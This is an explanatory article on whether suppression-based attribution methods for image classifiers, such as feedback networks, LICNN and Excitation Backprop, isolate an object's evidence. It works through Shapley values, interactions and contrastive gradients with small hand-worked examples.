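# Do attribution methods that suppress activity outside an object isolate the object's evidence in image classifiers?

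## What would it mean to isolate the evidence an object provides?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class for it, such as "dog" or "stove". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn millions of internal numbers from labelled photographs. Attribution methods try to explain a single classification by scoring how much each place in the picture mattered. The scores form an attribution map, which researchers usually display as a heat map over the picture. Some of these methods, the suppression methods, switch off or damp neurons around an object, so their maps show the object and little else. Whether such a map shows the evidence the object supplied depends on what "the object's evidence" means, and the phrase has several meanings, which give different numerical values.

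### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network processes a picture in layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights (kernels) across the output of the layer below, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums from one kernel form a grid of numbers, or channel, with high values wherever some pattern occurs, such as an edge in an early layer or perhaps a snout in a late one. A neuron is one position in one channel. Before a sum goes on to the next layer, it passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

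The final layer gives every class a score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total over all classes. The distinction matters for explanations because a class's probability can change when its score does not. Suppose "dog" scores 10 and its only rival, "cat", scores 8. The probability of "dog" is 88 per cent. If the cat score falls to 6, that probability rises to 98 per cent, although the dog score stays at 10. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the class score when they generated images to represent a class.

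They also produced an early form of attribution map, which uses the gradient of the class score. For each number in the picture, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. In a linear classifier these rates are the weights, but in a deep network they hold only for pictures close to the original. The gradient therefore describes the effect of small changes to a dog's fur, but may not predict well how the score would change if the dog were absent. Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the size of its gradient. They expected that "such pixels correspond to the object location", and used the same maps both to rank pixels by influence and to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent against the winner's 29.9, a respectable result for a network that had learned only from class labels.

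A neuron's receptive field is the region of the picture that can affect its value. With kernels three pixels wide that move one pixel at a time, the field is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second and 41 in the twentieth, and it grows faster when layers skip positions. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that pixels in the field do not count equally, because a central pixel reaches the neuron along many paths and a pixel at the edge along very few. In the simplest case they analyse, with equal weights and no ReLU, influence falls away from the centre roughly as a bell curve. After twenty such layers its standard deviation is less than four pixels, so the effective field is much smaller than the theoretical one. Even so, a neuron centred on a dog's ear can respond to the grass behind it, so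 a neuron's position does not determine which pixels produced its value.

### Localisation, faithfulness and isolation

People who see an attribution map that covers only a dog may draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence.

Localisation, meaning that the high scores fall on the object, is the easiest to check. One common measure records whether the highest-scoring point lies inside a region that a person has marked, and another takes the share of the total score inside that region. Neither requires changing the picture and running the classifier again. A map can even do well without any connection to the classifier. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video, includes a control that always points at the centre of the frame and still achieves substantial localisation scores, because the annotated objects tend to be near the centre. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in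 *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, note that scoring maps against boxes assumes the classifier relies only on what is inside the box.

A map is faithful to the extent that its scores agree with the classifier's reliance on each part of a picture, which an experimenter can measure by changing that part and recording how the output changes. Localisation can improve without a clear change in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scan slices, with and without an extra training objective that rewards consistent maps. The map's peak landed on the tumour in 36 per cent of cases with the objective and 27 per cent without it. Of three faithfulness measures, one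 improved (0.73 to 0.78), one worsened (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57. These shifts are about as large as the variation between data splits, and the experiment used a single random seed, so it is safer to read them as no clear change than as a trade-off. Both networks classified over 94 per cent of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the map's peak fell on the tumour in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. Earlier research had found that information outside the tumour can reveal its type in this dataset. A map that misses the tumour might therefore be unfaithful, or it might correctly show that the classifier relies on something else.

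Isolation is a stronger claim than faithfulness, and a suppression map seems to offer it. The numbers on the object are supposed to be the object's contribution to the output, with the background's contribution removed. A map can be faithful without achieving this. If a classifier relies on both the dog and the lawn, a faithful map marks both. Confining the map to the dog is not enough either, because the numbers there may include the lawn's effect on neurons at the dog's location.

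### A two-by-two comparison

A contribution is a difference between two outputs, so it needs something to be compared with. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?*, make this explicit: a feature is important only relative to a reference state in which it is missing. With an object and a background there are four states to consider. Suppose that a classifier gives them these scores for "dog":

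| | Background present | Background absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog present** | 10 | 6 |
| **Dog absent** | 3 | 1 |

If removing a dog from the full picture lowers the classifier's score from 10 to 3, the dog contributed 7. If adding the same dog to an empty picture raises the score from 1 to 6, the dog contributed 5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, lists both calculations among the rules in use. Occlusion, which covers part of a picture and records the drop in score, uses the first.

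The gap between 7 and 5 is the interaction. The four cells also give it directly, as 10 − 6 − 3 + 1 = 2. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses this expression for pairs of features, and it equals zero when the two do not interact. The background shows the same gap, since it adds 2 to an empty picture and 4 to a picture that already contains the dog.

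A single ReLU neuron can produce this kind of interaction. Suppose the neuron adds 2 from the dog and 2 from the lawn, then subtracts a fixed 2. It outputs 2 when both are present. With only one present the sum is 0, and with neither it is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the neuron sits above the dog, a method that credits the dog with everything the neurons above it produce will credit it with this 2, even though the neuron would output 0 without the lawn.

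A popular way to settle on one number is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Add the parts one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders. If the dog comes first it adds 5 and the background then adds 4. If the background comes first it adds 2 and the dog then adds 7. The averages are 6 for the dog and 3 for the background, and they sum to 9, exactly the rise from the empty picture to the full one. The other rules do not balance in this way:

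| Rule | Dog | Background | Interaction, listed separately | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each part to the empty picture | 5 | 2 | – | 7 |
| Remove each part from the full picture | 7 | 4 | – | 11 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 3 | – | 9 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Adding each part to an empty picture leaves out the interaction between the dog and the lawn, while removing each part from the full picture counts the interaction twice, once for each part. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so the dog's 6 includes one point that it gets only because the lawn is there. The index of Dhamdhere and colleagues reports the interaction separately, which makes the answer longer.

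"The object's evidence" therefore has no single value when object and background interact. The effect of removing the dog is 7, while the dog's contribution without the lawn is 5. Both are legitimate quantities, so the designer of an attribution method has to state which one the map is supposed to contain.

Interactions can also be negative. Khakzar and colleagues consider two features that are each sufficient alone. If the dog alone, the lawn alone and the two together all score 10, and the empty picture scores 1, then removing either part from the full picture leaves the score at 10. A removal test therefore gives both parts zero, while the Shapley value gives each 4.5.

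Even the sign of the interaction can depend on which output one examines. If we keep the original four scores and include a rival class that always scores 0, adding the dog raises the class's probability by 27 percentage points in an empty picture but only 5 in a picture with a background, because the background has already brought the probability to 95 per cent. The interaction is +2 in class scores but about −22 points in probabilities, with the same network and the same four pictures. *Explaining by Removing* treats a removal-based explanation as incomplete until its designer has chosen how to remove a part, which output to record, and how to summarise the changes. Choosing how to remove a part is awkward because a grey or blurred area is still something in the picture, and *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) warns that cutting out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped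 hole.

Trained networks do show such interactions. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, divided a photograph of a stove into patches and hid some of them. In one partly hidden version without the fire, the stove score was 9.00, and restoring the fire lowered it to 7.80. Yet the Shapley values of the patches covering the fire added up to 3.60, because the fire raised the score in versions where little else was visible. Similarly, a flag lowered the flagpole score from 9.87 to 7.05 when the rest of the visible image already gave a high score, but its Shapley total was still 3.76. The researchers selected regions that showed this reversal, so the examples show that it happens in natural photographs, but not how often.

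### When a blank background is correct

If an attribution map is meant to show what a classifier relies on, a blank area outside the object means that the background contributed nothing, whether or not the object was present. That may be true of one classifier and false of another for the same image.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built such a pair. They pasted objects of ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with every object class appearing in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier to random guessing but did not lower the scene classifier's accuracy. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene classifier fell to guessing, while the object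 classifier remained accurate. For a dog in a bamboo forest, a map confined to the dog is therefore a fair account of the object classifier but nearly the opposite of the truth about the scene classifier. The picture and the map are not enough to tell which case applies.

Rao and colleagues go further and make the correct answer certain by arranging four pictures in a grid but passing each one through the network separately. The score for one picture then cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution to those three is an error. This guarantee does not hold for an ordinary classifier, because its score can depend on the whole picture.

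Yang and Kim also deliberately broke the usual link between objects and scenes. Ordinary photographs preserve that link, and networks trained on them tend to fall between the two extremes. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that current models lose 12 to 16 percentage points of accuracy when a plain or noise background replaces the natural one. With the object removed, six representative models still ranked its class first in 13.3 per cent of pictures on average. For such models, a test on a blank background shows at best approximately what they rely on, and the quality of that approximation will vary by class and picture.

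Alternatively, the map may be meant to isolate the object's contribution. The background is then blank by design, and the blank area doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the background. The test is whether the scores inside the object's outline add up to the object's contribution alone, which is 5 in the worked example. If they add up to 7, the scores on the dog still include the background's contribution.

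## How do methods switch off neurons around an object?

Two methods from overlapping research teams try to produce a map of the object alone. They run the picture through a trained classifier, work out which neurons matter to a chosen class, set the others to zero, and run the picture again to get the map. The 2015 feedback network switches off neurons individually, while the 2018 lateral-inhibition network switches them off by location, comparing each location with its surroundings. Neither method is given an object mask, so whether the remaining active neurons match the object depends on the rule for switching off the others.

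### Gates that raise the class score

A ReLU already works as a gate: in effect it multiplies the incoming sum by 1 or 0, depending on the sign. In 2015 Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Look and Think Twice*, placed a second gate behind every ReLU and let the class under examination control it. For the class "dog", they look for the gate values that make the dog score high while leaving few neurons on. In symbols, they maximise

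s(z) − λ · Σz

where z stands for all the gates, s(z) is the class score with those gates in place, Σz is the sum of the gate values, and λ is a price for each open gate.

If every gate must be either 0 or 1, the search is hopeless for a network with millions of neurons, because each extra gate doubles the number of combinations. Cao and colleagues therefore allow any value between 0 and 1 and improve the gates in rounds. Each round has a forward pass, which computes the score, and a backward pass, which works from the score down through the layers and gives the gradient for every gate. Then each gate moves by

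0.1 × (gradient of the score with respect to the gate − λ)

and any gate that leaves the permitted range returns to 0 or 1. The procedure stops after 10 to 50 rounds.

Because a gate multiplies its neuron's output, the gradient for the gate is that output times the effect of one more unit of it on the score. For a neuron that feeds the score directly, this is simply the neuron's contribution, and the gate closes if the contribution is smaller than λ. Here are four such neurons, with invented numbers, a λ of 0.5 and all gates open at the start:

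| Neuron responds to | Output | Weight for "dog" | Contribution | Gate after 10 rounds | Gate after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's snout | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog's pointed ears | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog's tail | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The dog score rises from 5.1 to 7. The gate for the ears closes, even though the ears are part of the dog, because pointed ears count against the class in this example. The lawn's gate stays open because the lawn supports the class. The objective does not depend on where a neuron is in the picture. A penalty above 1 would close the lawn's gate, but it would also close the gate of any neuron on the dog that contributes less than the penalty.

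The choice of λ therefore matters a good deal, but Cao and colleagues give no value for it. They also start every gate at 1 in one passage and at its ReLU's output in another. This difference could change a map, because a gate can take many rounds to close. The tail neuron's gate, for example, is still more than half open after 10 rounds and closed after 25. For what they call high-level layers, they use only the sign of the gradient. Anyone who rebuilds the method has to settle these points without guidance from the paper.

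Once the gates are fixed, the last step is to compute an ordinary gradient map. With every ReLU and gate held in its current state, the class score is a linear function of the picture, with one weight for each colour value of each pixel. Cao and colleagues take the largest absolute weight among a pixel's three colours, as Simonyan and colleagues did for the unaltered network. The map shows how sensitive the gated network's score is to each pixel. These sensitivities have no sign, so they do not add up to a contribution, and their total over the dog corresponds to neither the 5 nor the 7 in the earlier two-by-two example.

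### One objective, two different maps

Three years later, the method's successor dropped the penalty λ. In *Feedback Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Localization and Segmentation*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2018) write that the earlier model "suffers from more noise". They fix each ReLU in its state from the first forward pass, which makes the score much easier to maximise, and close a gate when the score's gradient at that gate is negative. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, closing such a gate raises the score or leaves it unchanged.

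They apply this rule in two orders. "Selective pruning" starts at the lowest layer and works upwards, updating the neurons' outputs as it goes, while "recovering" starts at the top and works downwards, updating the gradients instead. The researchers prove that each order reaches a local optimum, a setting that the procedure cannot improve further. Yet on a picture of an elephant and a zebra, pruning produced a different map for each animal, while recovering showed much the same content whichever animal was the target. Both procedures are designed to raise the class score, so that goal is evidently not enough to determine which neurons stay on. A map that shows only the zebra therefore depends partly on the order of the computation.

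In practice, Cao and colleagues compare each gradient with its layer's mean instead of zero, which they consider more robust to noise. Pruning then settles after about five rounds. *Feedback convolutional neural network in applications of computer vision* (Liu, 2016), a doctoral thesis by a member of the 2015 team, replaces the slow iteration with a faster approximation that uses binary gates.

All these versions draw on a theory of human attention called biased competition. *Analysis of Biased Competition and Cooperation for Attention in the Cerebral Cortex* explains that the things in view compete for processing, and attention favours whatever is relevant to the current task. The losers fade because the winners inhibit them. *Competition explains limited attention and perceptual resources* traces this to mutually inhibitory connections, where a neuron that fires faster lowers the firing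 rate of another. The feedback network has no such connections. Each gate carries the same penalty however active its neighbours are, and gates influence one another only through the score. The theory may have suggested the design, but it provides no evidence that the closed neurons are the ones that carried the background.

Gates can remove the effect of a distractor if they are trained to do so. Hu and Jacobs (2025), in *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, froze a network that recognised single handwritten digits and gave it pictures containing two. On its own, it named the requested digit in 39.67 per cent of cases. They then trained a second network to turn the cue "left" or "right" into gate values for one of the first network's layers, and accuracy rose to 93.62 per cent. The evidence is in the classifier's output, which names the cued digit despite the other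 one. Training took 80,000 pictures with known answers, and one of the 16 channels of gates in their illustrated example still remained open across the whole picture. The 2015 feedback network sets its gates using only one picture and one class score.

### Competition between neighbouring locations

LICNN, the lateral-inhibition network, compares neighbouring neurons. Cao, Huang and colleagues presented it in *Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention and Saliency Detection* (2018) as an addition to any trained classifier. Most of their tests use VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

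1. Run the picture forward and pick a class, normally the predicted one.
2. Run a backward pass from that class. At every ReLU neuron this gives the gradient of the class score with respect to the neuron's output, which Cao and colleagues call its contribution weight.
3. In each ReLU layer, keep only the highest contribution weight at each location. A layer with 512 channels shrinks to a single grid of numbers.
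4. Divide that grid by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values.
5. Compute an inhibition value for each location from the 7-by-7 zone around it. Mark the location for closing unless its own value is higher.
6. Set all channels at the marked locations to zero, then run another forward and backward pass.
7. In each layer, add up the channels to get one grid. Enlarge the grids to the size of the picture, add them together and divide the result by its L2 norm.

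Despite its name, the contribution weight in step 2 is a rate per unit of the neuron's output. A neuron with output 0.01 and weight 2 contributes about 0.02 to the score, and one with output 5 and weight 1 contributes about 5, but LICNN ranks the first higher because its weight is larger. Ranking by the feedback network's gradients, which include the output, would reverse the order.

In step 3, LICNN also keeps or suppresses all the channels at a location in a layer together, whereas the feedback network treats each neuron separately. If one channel has a high weight, LICNN keeps every other channel at that location too, including channels that respond to the background or count against the class.

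The inhibition value has two parts:

a · e^(−m) + b · Σ d · e^(−d) · max(0, u − x)

Here x is the value at the location, m is the mean of its zone, u is a neighbour's value, and d is that neighbour's distance divided by 7. The sum runs over the 48 neighbours. Cao and colleagues set a to 0.1 and b to 0.9, and say they chose these values "intuitively".

The first part, the average term, gets smaller as the zone's mean rises, so a location in a strong neighbourhood stays active more easily. The second, the differential term, counts only neighbours with higher values than the location itself, so it should switch off the weak locations just outside an object's edge.

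A grid of 16 numbers is enough to follow the calculation by hand. Suppose that the highest contribution weights in a tiny layer look like this, with lawn on the left and a dog on the right:

| Lawn | Lawn | Dog | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The squares add to 6, so the L2 norm is about 2.45 and the four columns become 0.041, 0.082, 0.327 and 0.367. To keep the arithmetic short, let the zone be 3 by 3, with distances divided by 3. The distance weight d · e^(−d) is 0.239 for a neighbour beside, above or below a location, and 0.294 for a diagonal neighbour.

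For example, the location in the second row and second column is on the lawn. Its zone has a mean of 0.150, so the average term is 0.1 · e^(−0.150) = 0.086. Three of the location's neighbours, all on the dog, exceed its value by 0.245 each. Their distance weights add up to 0.827, so the differential term is 0.9 × 0.827 × 0.245 = 0.182. The two terms give a total inhibition of 0.268, well above the location's own value of 0.082, so the location closes.

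The dog location to its right has a zone mean of 0.259 and an average term of 0.077. Its three higher neighbours exceed it by 0.041, which adds 0.030. The total of about 0.11 is far below 0.327, so the location stays open. On this grid, the formula works as Cao and colleagues describe.

The full 7-by-7 zone inhibits more strongly, because the differential term sums over the neighbours instead of averaging them. The 48 distance weights add up to about 12.2. If every neighbour exceeds a location by a tenth of the location's own value, the differential term alone comes to 1.09 times that value, which switches the location off. This can happen wherever the contribution weights dip slightly, as easily in the middle of a dog as on a lawn. But a strong patch of lawn more than three steps from the dog receives no inhibition from it. The zone spans 7 pixels of the picture in VGG-16's first layers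 and 112, half the picture's width, in its last convolutional layers.

The distance weights do not match their description either. Cao and colleagues say that the nearest and farthest neighbours inhibit least, so the weight should rise and then fall with distance. But d · e^(−d) peaks at d = 1, and dividing the distances by 7 puts even the corner of the zone at only d = 0.61. The weight therefore rises throughout the zone, from 0.124 for an adjacent neighbour to 0.331 for a corner. Without the division, it falls from the nearest neighbour outwards. For the weight to rise and then fall within the zone, the divisor would have to be about 2.

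### Mach bands

LICNN is modelled on lateral inhibition, in which active neurons damp their neighbours and so sharpen contrast. Cao and colleagues illustrate it with Mach bands, thin stripes that people see where a gradual change from dark to light meets an even area, even though the stripes are not in the picture. Ernst Mach described the bands in the nineteenth century and conjectured that neighbouring cells in the retina inhibit one another.

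That explanation is now less widely accepted. Kingdom (2014) points out in *Mach bands explained by response normalization* that simple filter models of lateral inhibition predict the largest bands at an abrupt step between two shades, where people see none. *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle* repeats the objection and adds that the bands look strongest on ramps of intermediate width. Kingdom's model instead adjusts the strength of coarse and fine filters to make their responses more equal.

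The analogy to lateral inhibition is a weak reason to trust LICNN's maps, although none of this counts against the algorithm itself. The analogy is also loose, because locations in LICNN inhibit one another according to their gradients for a chosen class, not their activity.

VGG-16 learned its weights without LICNN's gates. A closer parallel would be a network that has inhibition while it learns. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) describes one, with a rule modelled on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In each layer, the rule averages a unit's eight neighbours in the layer's input and uses the result to regulate the unit's output. The rule stays fixed during training, and the weights adapt to it.

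### A threshold that depends on scale

The hand calculation used a grid of 16 locations, but the first layers of VGG-16 have 224 × 224 = 50,176. The published formula doesn't account for this difference. Dividing a grid by its L2 norm makes the squares of its values add up to 1, however many locations there are. The values therefore get smaller as more locations share that total, but the constant a, which sets the basic level of inhibition, stays at 0.1.

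It follows that at most 133 locations can survive. The squares of the 49 values in a zone add up to at most 1, so their mean m is highest when every value is 1/7. The average term is therefore at least 0.1 · e^(−1/7) = 0.0867. The differential term is never negative, so a location needs a value above 0.0867 to survive. The square of 0.0867 is about 0.0075, and at most 133 such squares fit into a total of 1.

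| Grid in VGG-16 | Convolutional layers | Locations | Largest share that can stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 2 | 50,176 | 0.3% |
| 112 × 112 | 2 | 12,544 | 1.1% |
| 56 × 56 | 3 | 3,136 | 4.2% |
| 28 × 28 | 3 | 784 | 17% |
| 14 × 14 | 3 | 196 | 68% |

These figures come from the formula, not from measuring LICNN in operation. They are also generous. For example, if the surviving locations all had the same value, there could be at most 120.

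The first rows are hard to reconcile with the published results. In the first layer, 133 locations cover less area than a 12-by-12-pixel square, and all later layers would depend on what passes through them. Yet Cao and colleagues report that objects stand out in every hidden layer, and their examples include first-layer maps of a dog and a person. The average term would also barely protect strong neighbourhoods, because it could only vary between 0.0867 and about 0.1.

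Stretching the small example to full size makes each of its four columns 56 columns wide and the grid 224 rows high. The dog and the lawn keep their proportions, but the highest value after normalisation is now 0.0066. As a result, every location closes and no information about the picture gets past this layer.

Suppose instead that the program divides the grid by its highest value. The dog's right half has the value 1, and the lawn has 0.11 and 0.22. In an even area the average term closes only values below about 0.091, so the lawn stays open there. The formula closes three columns of lawn beside the dog and three more where the lawn's value rises from 0.11 to 0.22. The other 218 of 224 columns stay open. So with the same a, b and gradients, the formula can remove the whole picture or keep nearly all of it, depending on the scale. Presumably the program behind the published maps used a scale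 at which the result looks right, but the formula does not determine that scale.

Marcinek (2020) gives a different reading in *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention*. He computes the inhibition values from the raw contribution weights, then divides the grid of inhibition values by its L2 norm. A location survives if its raw weight exceeds its normalised inhibition value. He also treats positions beyond the edge of the grid as zeros, which the original paper does not specify.

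His version has no ceiling of 133, but it also depends on scale. In the stretched example with its original values of 0.1 to 0.9, the normalised inhibition stays below 0.05 everywhere, so every location remains open. If all the gradients are a thousand times smaller, the average term dominates. The inhibition is then about 0.1 everywhere before normalisation and 1/224, or 0.0045, afterwards. The highest contribution weight is only 0.0009, so every location closes. Gradients can easily differ by this much, for instance between a class score and a probability close to 1.

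Marcinek had no original program to compare with, and he cut his test pictures out of a screenshot of the paper. He judged that his maps located the dalmatians in them extremely well. It isn't surprising that his rule gave workable results, because real gradients vary far more from place to place than the four flat columns above. But his rule and the published one differ in what they normalise, and we can't tell from a good-looking map which neurons the original program switched off.

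### From open locations to a finished map

After the second forward and backward pass, LICNN can produce two kinds of map. A response-based map sums the neurons' outputs, and a gradient-based map sums their contribution weights. Cao and colleagues use the gradient-based map to locate a particular class and the response-based map to find whatever stands out in a picture.

Response-based and gradient-based maps can both mark a location as positive when it supplies evidence against the class. For example, an open location might have two channels, one with an output of 5 and a weight of −1 for "dog", and the other with an output of 1 and a weight of 2. The response-based map shows 6 and the gradient-based map shows 1. But the channels' combined contribution to the dog score, output times weight, is −5 + 2 = −3, so the location is evidence against "dog". In a response-based map, the class affects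 only which locations are open. At an open location, a neuron that responds strongly to grass adds as much as one that responds equally strongly to fur.

The final division by the L2 norm also removes the scale. A map has the same overall size whether the class score is 2 or 20, so its numbers can at best show how importance is distributed over the picture. To test whether they match the object's contribution, one would first have to undo the normalisation. Step 7 is also ambiguous. The paper's summary of the algorithm normalises each layer's grid before adding the grids, while only the normalisation at the end appears in the main text. If only the sum is normalised, layers with large numbers dominate the map. In the later feedback network, Cao and colleagues also add up gradient maps from all layers and normalise the sum.

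For salient-object detection, the task of outlining the most noticeable objects in an image, LICNN repeats the whole procedure for the five highest-scoring classes and adds the five response-based maps. Sometimes the classes are closely related, as for one of Marcinek's pictures, where they were the dog breeds dalmatian, English setter, Great Dane, whippet and German short-haired pointer. For another picture they were bottle cap, eft (a young newt), dung beetle, ringneck snake and ground beetle. The sum for this second picture does not explain why the network chose "bottle cap", because four of the five maps are for other classes.

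Cao and colleagues argue that such a sum can find objects outside the classifier's list of classes, since different objects share visual parts. Marcinek found that his maps did not highlight some people who were clearly visible in the foreground, and suggests this is because ImageNet has no class for people. He still used these five-class maps to choose which parts of a picture to blur when he studied the influence of backgrounds.

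For their benchmark results, Cao and colleagues then refine the summed map with an existing optimisation technique that treats it as a first guess at the foreground. This improved the scores on all four of their test collections. On ECSSD, a set of 1,000 complex photographs, it reduced the average error per pixel from 0.180 to 0.129. Because the refinement happens after the classifier has run, the cleaner outline contains no additional information about what the classifier used.

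## How do methods damp only the backward signal?

The feedback network and LICNN run the classifier a second time with some neurons switched off, so the finished map is based on a different score from the one the classifier first gave the picture. Other suppression methods run the classifier once, leave every neuron as it is, and change only the signal passed back from the class score to the picture. But the values they pass back are usually no longer gradients, and their meaning depends on the rule that produced them.

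### Shares of a signal

Excitation Backprop, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, starts with a signal of 1 at the chosen class. Each neuron that receives some of the signal divides it among the neurons that feed it. The share of a feeding neuron j is

(output of j × weight of j) / (sum of these products over all positive weights)

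and a neuron with a negative weight gets nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a random walk down the network, in which the inputs compete to be the next step and strong ones usually win. They call it a probabilistic winner-take-all process. A neuron's value is the probability that the walk passes through it.

The four neurons from the feedback network's example contributed 6 (snout), −2 (pointed ears), 1 (lawn) and 0.1 (tail) to the dog score. Excitation Backprop drops the negative contribution from the ears and divides the others by their sum, 7.1, which gives the snout 85 per cent of the signal, the lawn 14 per cent and the tail 1 per cent. The lawn keeps its share because the rule depends only on the neurons' outputs and weights. Doubling every weight into the class would double the score but leave the shares unchanged.

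The walk can stop before it reaches the pixels. Zhang and colleagues stop it at a layer, such as the fourth pooling layer in VGG-16, that they choose for each network on a separate set of pictures. They then add up the channels at that layer and enlarge the resulting grid.

These maps often fail to separate classes. If a picture shows a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" still marks the zebra, because very active neurons receive a large share whichever class the walk starts from. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a contrastive form. For "elephant", they construct a "non-elephant" unit by negating every weight of the "elephant" unit. They compute the shares for both units in the layer just below the output and subtract the "non-elephant" shares from the "elephant" shares. They then pass the difference down by the usual rule and set negative values in the finished map to zero.

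In the dog example, the "non-dog" unit gets all its signal from the ears. The subtraction leaves the snout with 0.85, the lawn with 0.14, the tail with 0.01 and the ears with −1. Nothing cancels at this layer, because each neuron's weight has only one sign. Cancellation starts one layer lower, where the snout and ear neurons may share inputs. Suppose a fur neuron supplies half the input of each. It receives 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08 and disappears from the map. Yet it contributes half of 6 minus half of 2, or +2, to the dog score, twice as much as the lawn, which stays on the map. The fur neuron disappears because the method gives the evidence for and against the class equal totals, although the actual totals here are 7.1 and 2.

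That equalising step helps the maps point at the right object. Zhang and colleagues tested this on photographs that showed a small target object alongside objects of other classes. With the classifier GoogLeNet, contrast raised the share of maps whose peak fell on the object from 60.4 to 72.3 per cent, and leaving out the normalisation lowered the share by about 29 percentage points. But when they used the maps to draw boxes around whole objects in ImageNet pictures, contrast raised the error rate from 38.7 to 57.0 per cent, because the contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of an object. Without contrast, the method did about as well as the feedback network (38.8 per cent) and needed one backward pass instead of many rounds.

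Contrast also left some context in place. Zhang and colleagues report a failure in which the network's attention fell on a faucet because faucets often occur with sinks. The map failed to localise the sink, but if the classifier has learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map fairly describes what the classifier does.

### The gradient after softmax

An ordinary gradient also becomes contrastive if one takes it from the class probability instead of the class score. Write s for scores and p for probabilities. The softmax formula, in logarithms, is

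ln p(dog) = s(dog) − ln Σ e^s

where the sum runs over all classes. Now take the gradient of both sides with respect to the picture, or to any neuron's output. The left side becomes ∇p(dog) / p(dog). On the right, the gradient of the logarithm weights each class's gradient by e^s divided by the total, which is that class's probability. Multiplying through by p(dog) gives

∇p(dog) = p(dog) · [∇s(dog) − Σ p(k) · ∇s(k)]

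with k running over all classes, including "dog". The gradient after softmax is therefore the class probability times the difference between the gradient of the class's own score and the probability-weighted average gradient of all scores. With "cat" as the only rival, it simplifies to

∇p(dog) = p(dog) · p(cat) · [∇s(dog) − ∇s(cat)]

so whatever raises both scores at the same rate cancels. Here is a linear example with invented contributions, in which the scores are again 10 for "dog" and 8 for "cat":

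| Evidence | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Snout | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lawn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sofa | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Contrast removes most of the object's evidence, including all of the fur's contribution, which is 60 per cent of the dog score. It keeps all of the evidence from the background lawn, which supplies 10 per cent of the score and makes up a third of the positive evidence that remains. If the rival class were "stove", which gains nothing from fur, the map would show the fur's full contribution of 6.

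*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". Fur explains why the classifier gave "dog" a high score, but not why it preferred "dog" to "cat". A contrastive map removes background only to the extent that the background supports the competing classes equally, so a lawn that favours "dog" over "cat" should stay on the map.

The derivation also explains why Marcinek found each LICNN map "more focused on its category" when he took gradients after softmax instead of before it. He wrote that the reason needed more research. The top five classes for his picture were all dog breeds. A neuron that responds to fur probably raises all five scores, so before softmax it has a high contribution weight for each breed and helps to keep the same locations open in every map. After softmax, these weights largely cancel, so locations that distinguish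 a dalmatian from an English setter, perhaps those with spots, have the advantage when LICNN compares neighbours.

Some of the extra focus could also come from having fewer open locations. Besides creating the contrast, softmax multiplies the gradients by p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 for a class with a probability of 0.999, and Marcinek's gating rule closes more locations when gradients are small. Rescaling the gradients to their former size before computing the inhibition would separate this effect from that of the contrast.

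Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated earlier experiments on such contrasts with a VGG-16 trained to identify bird species. They used pictures in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10 per cent. Ordinary maps for the two most likely species were much alike, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. They then kept only the regions that a map marked as positive and blurred the rest. The second species' share of the pair's combined probability rose from 29 per cent in the original pictures to 46 per cent with ordinary maps from Grad-CAM, a method that weights the channels of a late layer by their average gradients, and to 76 per cent with the contrastive version.

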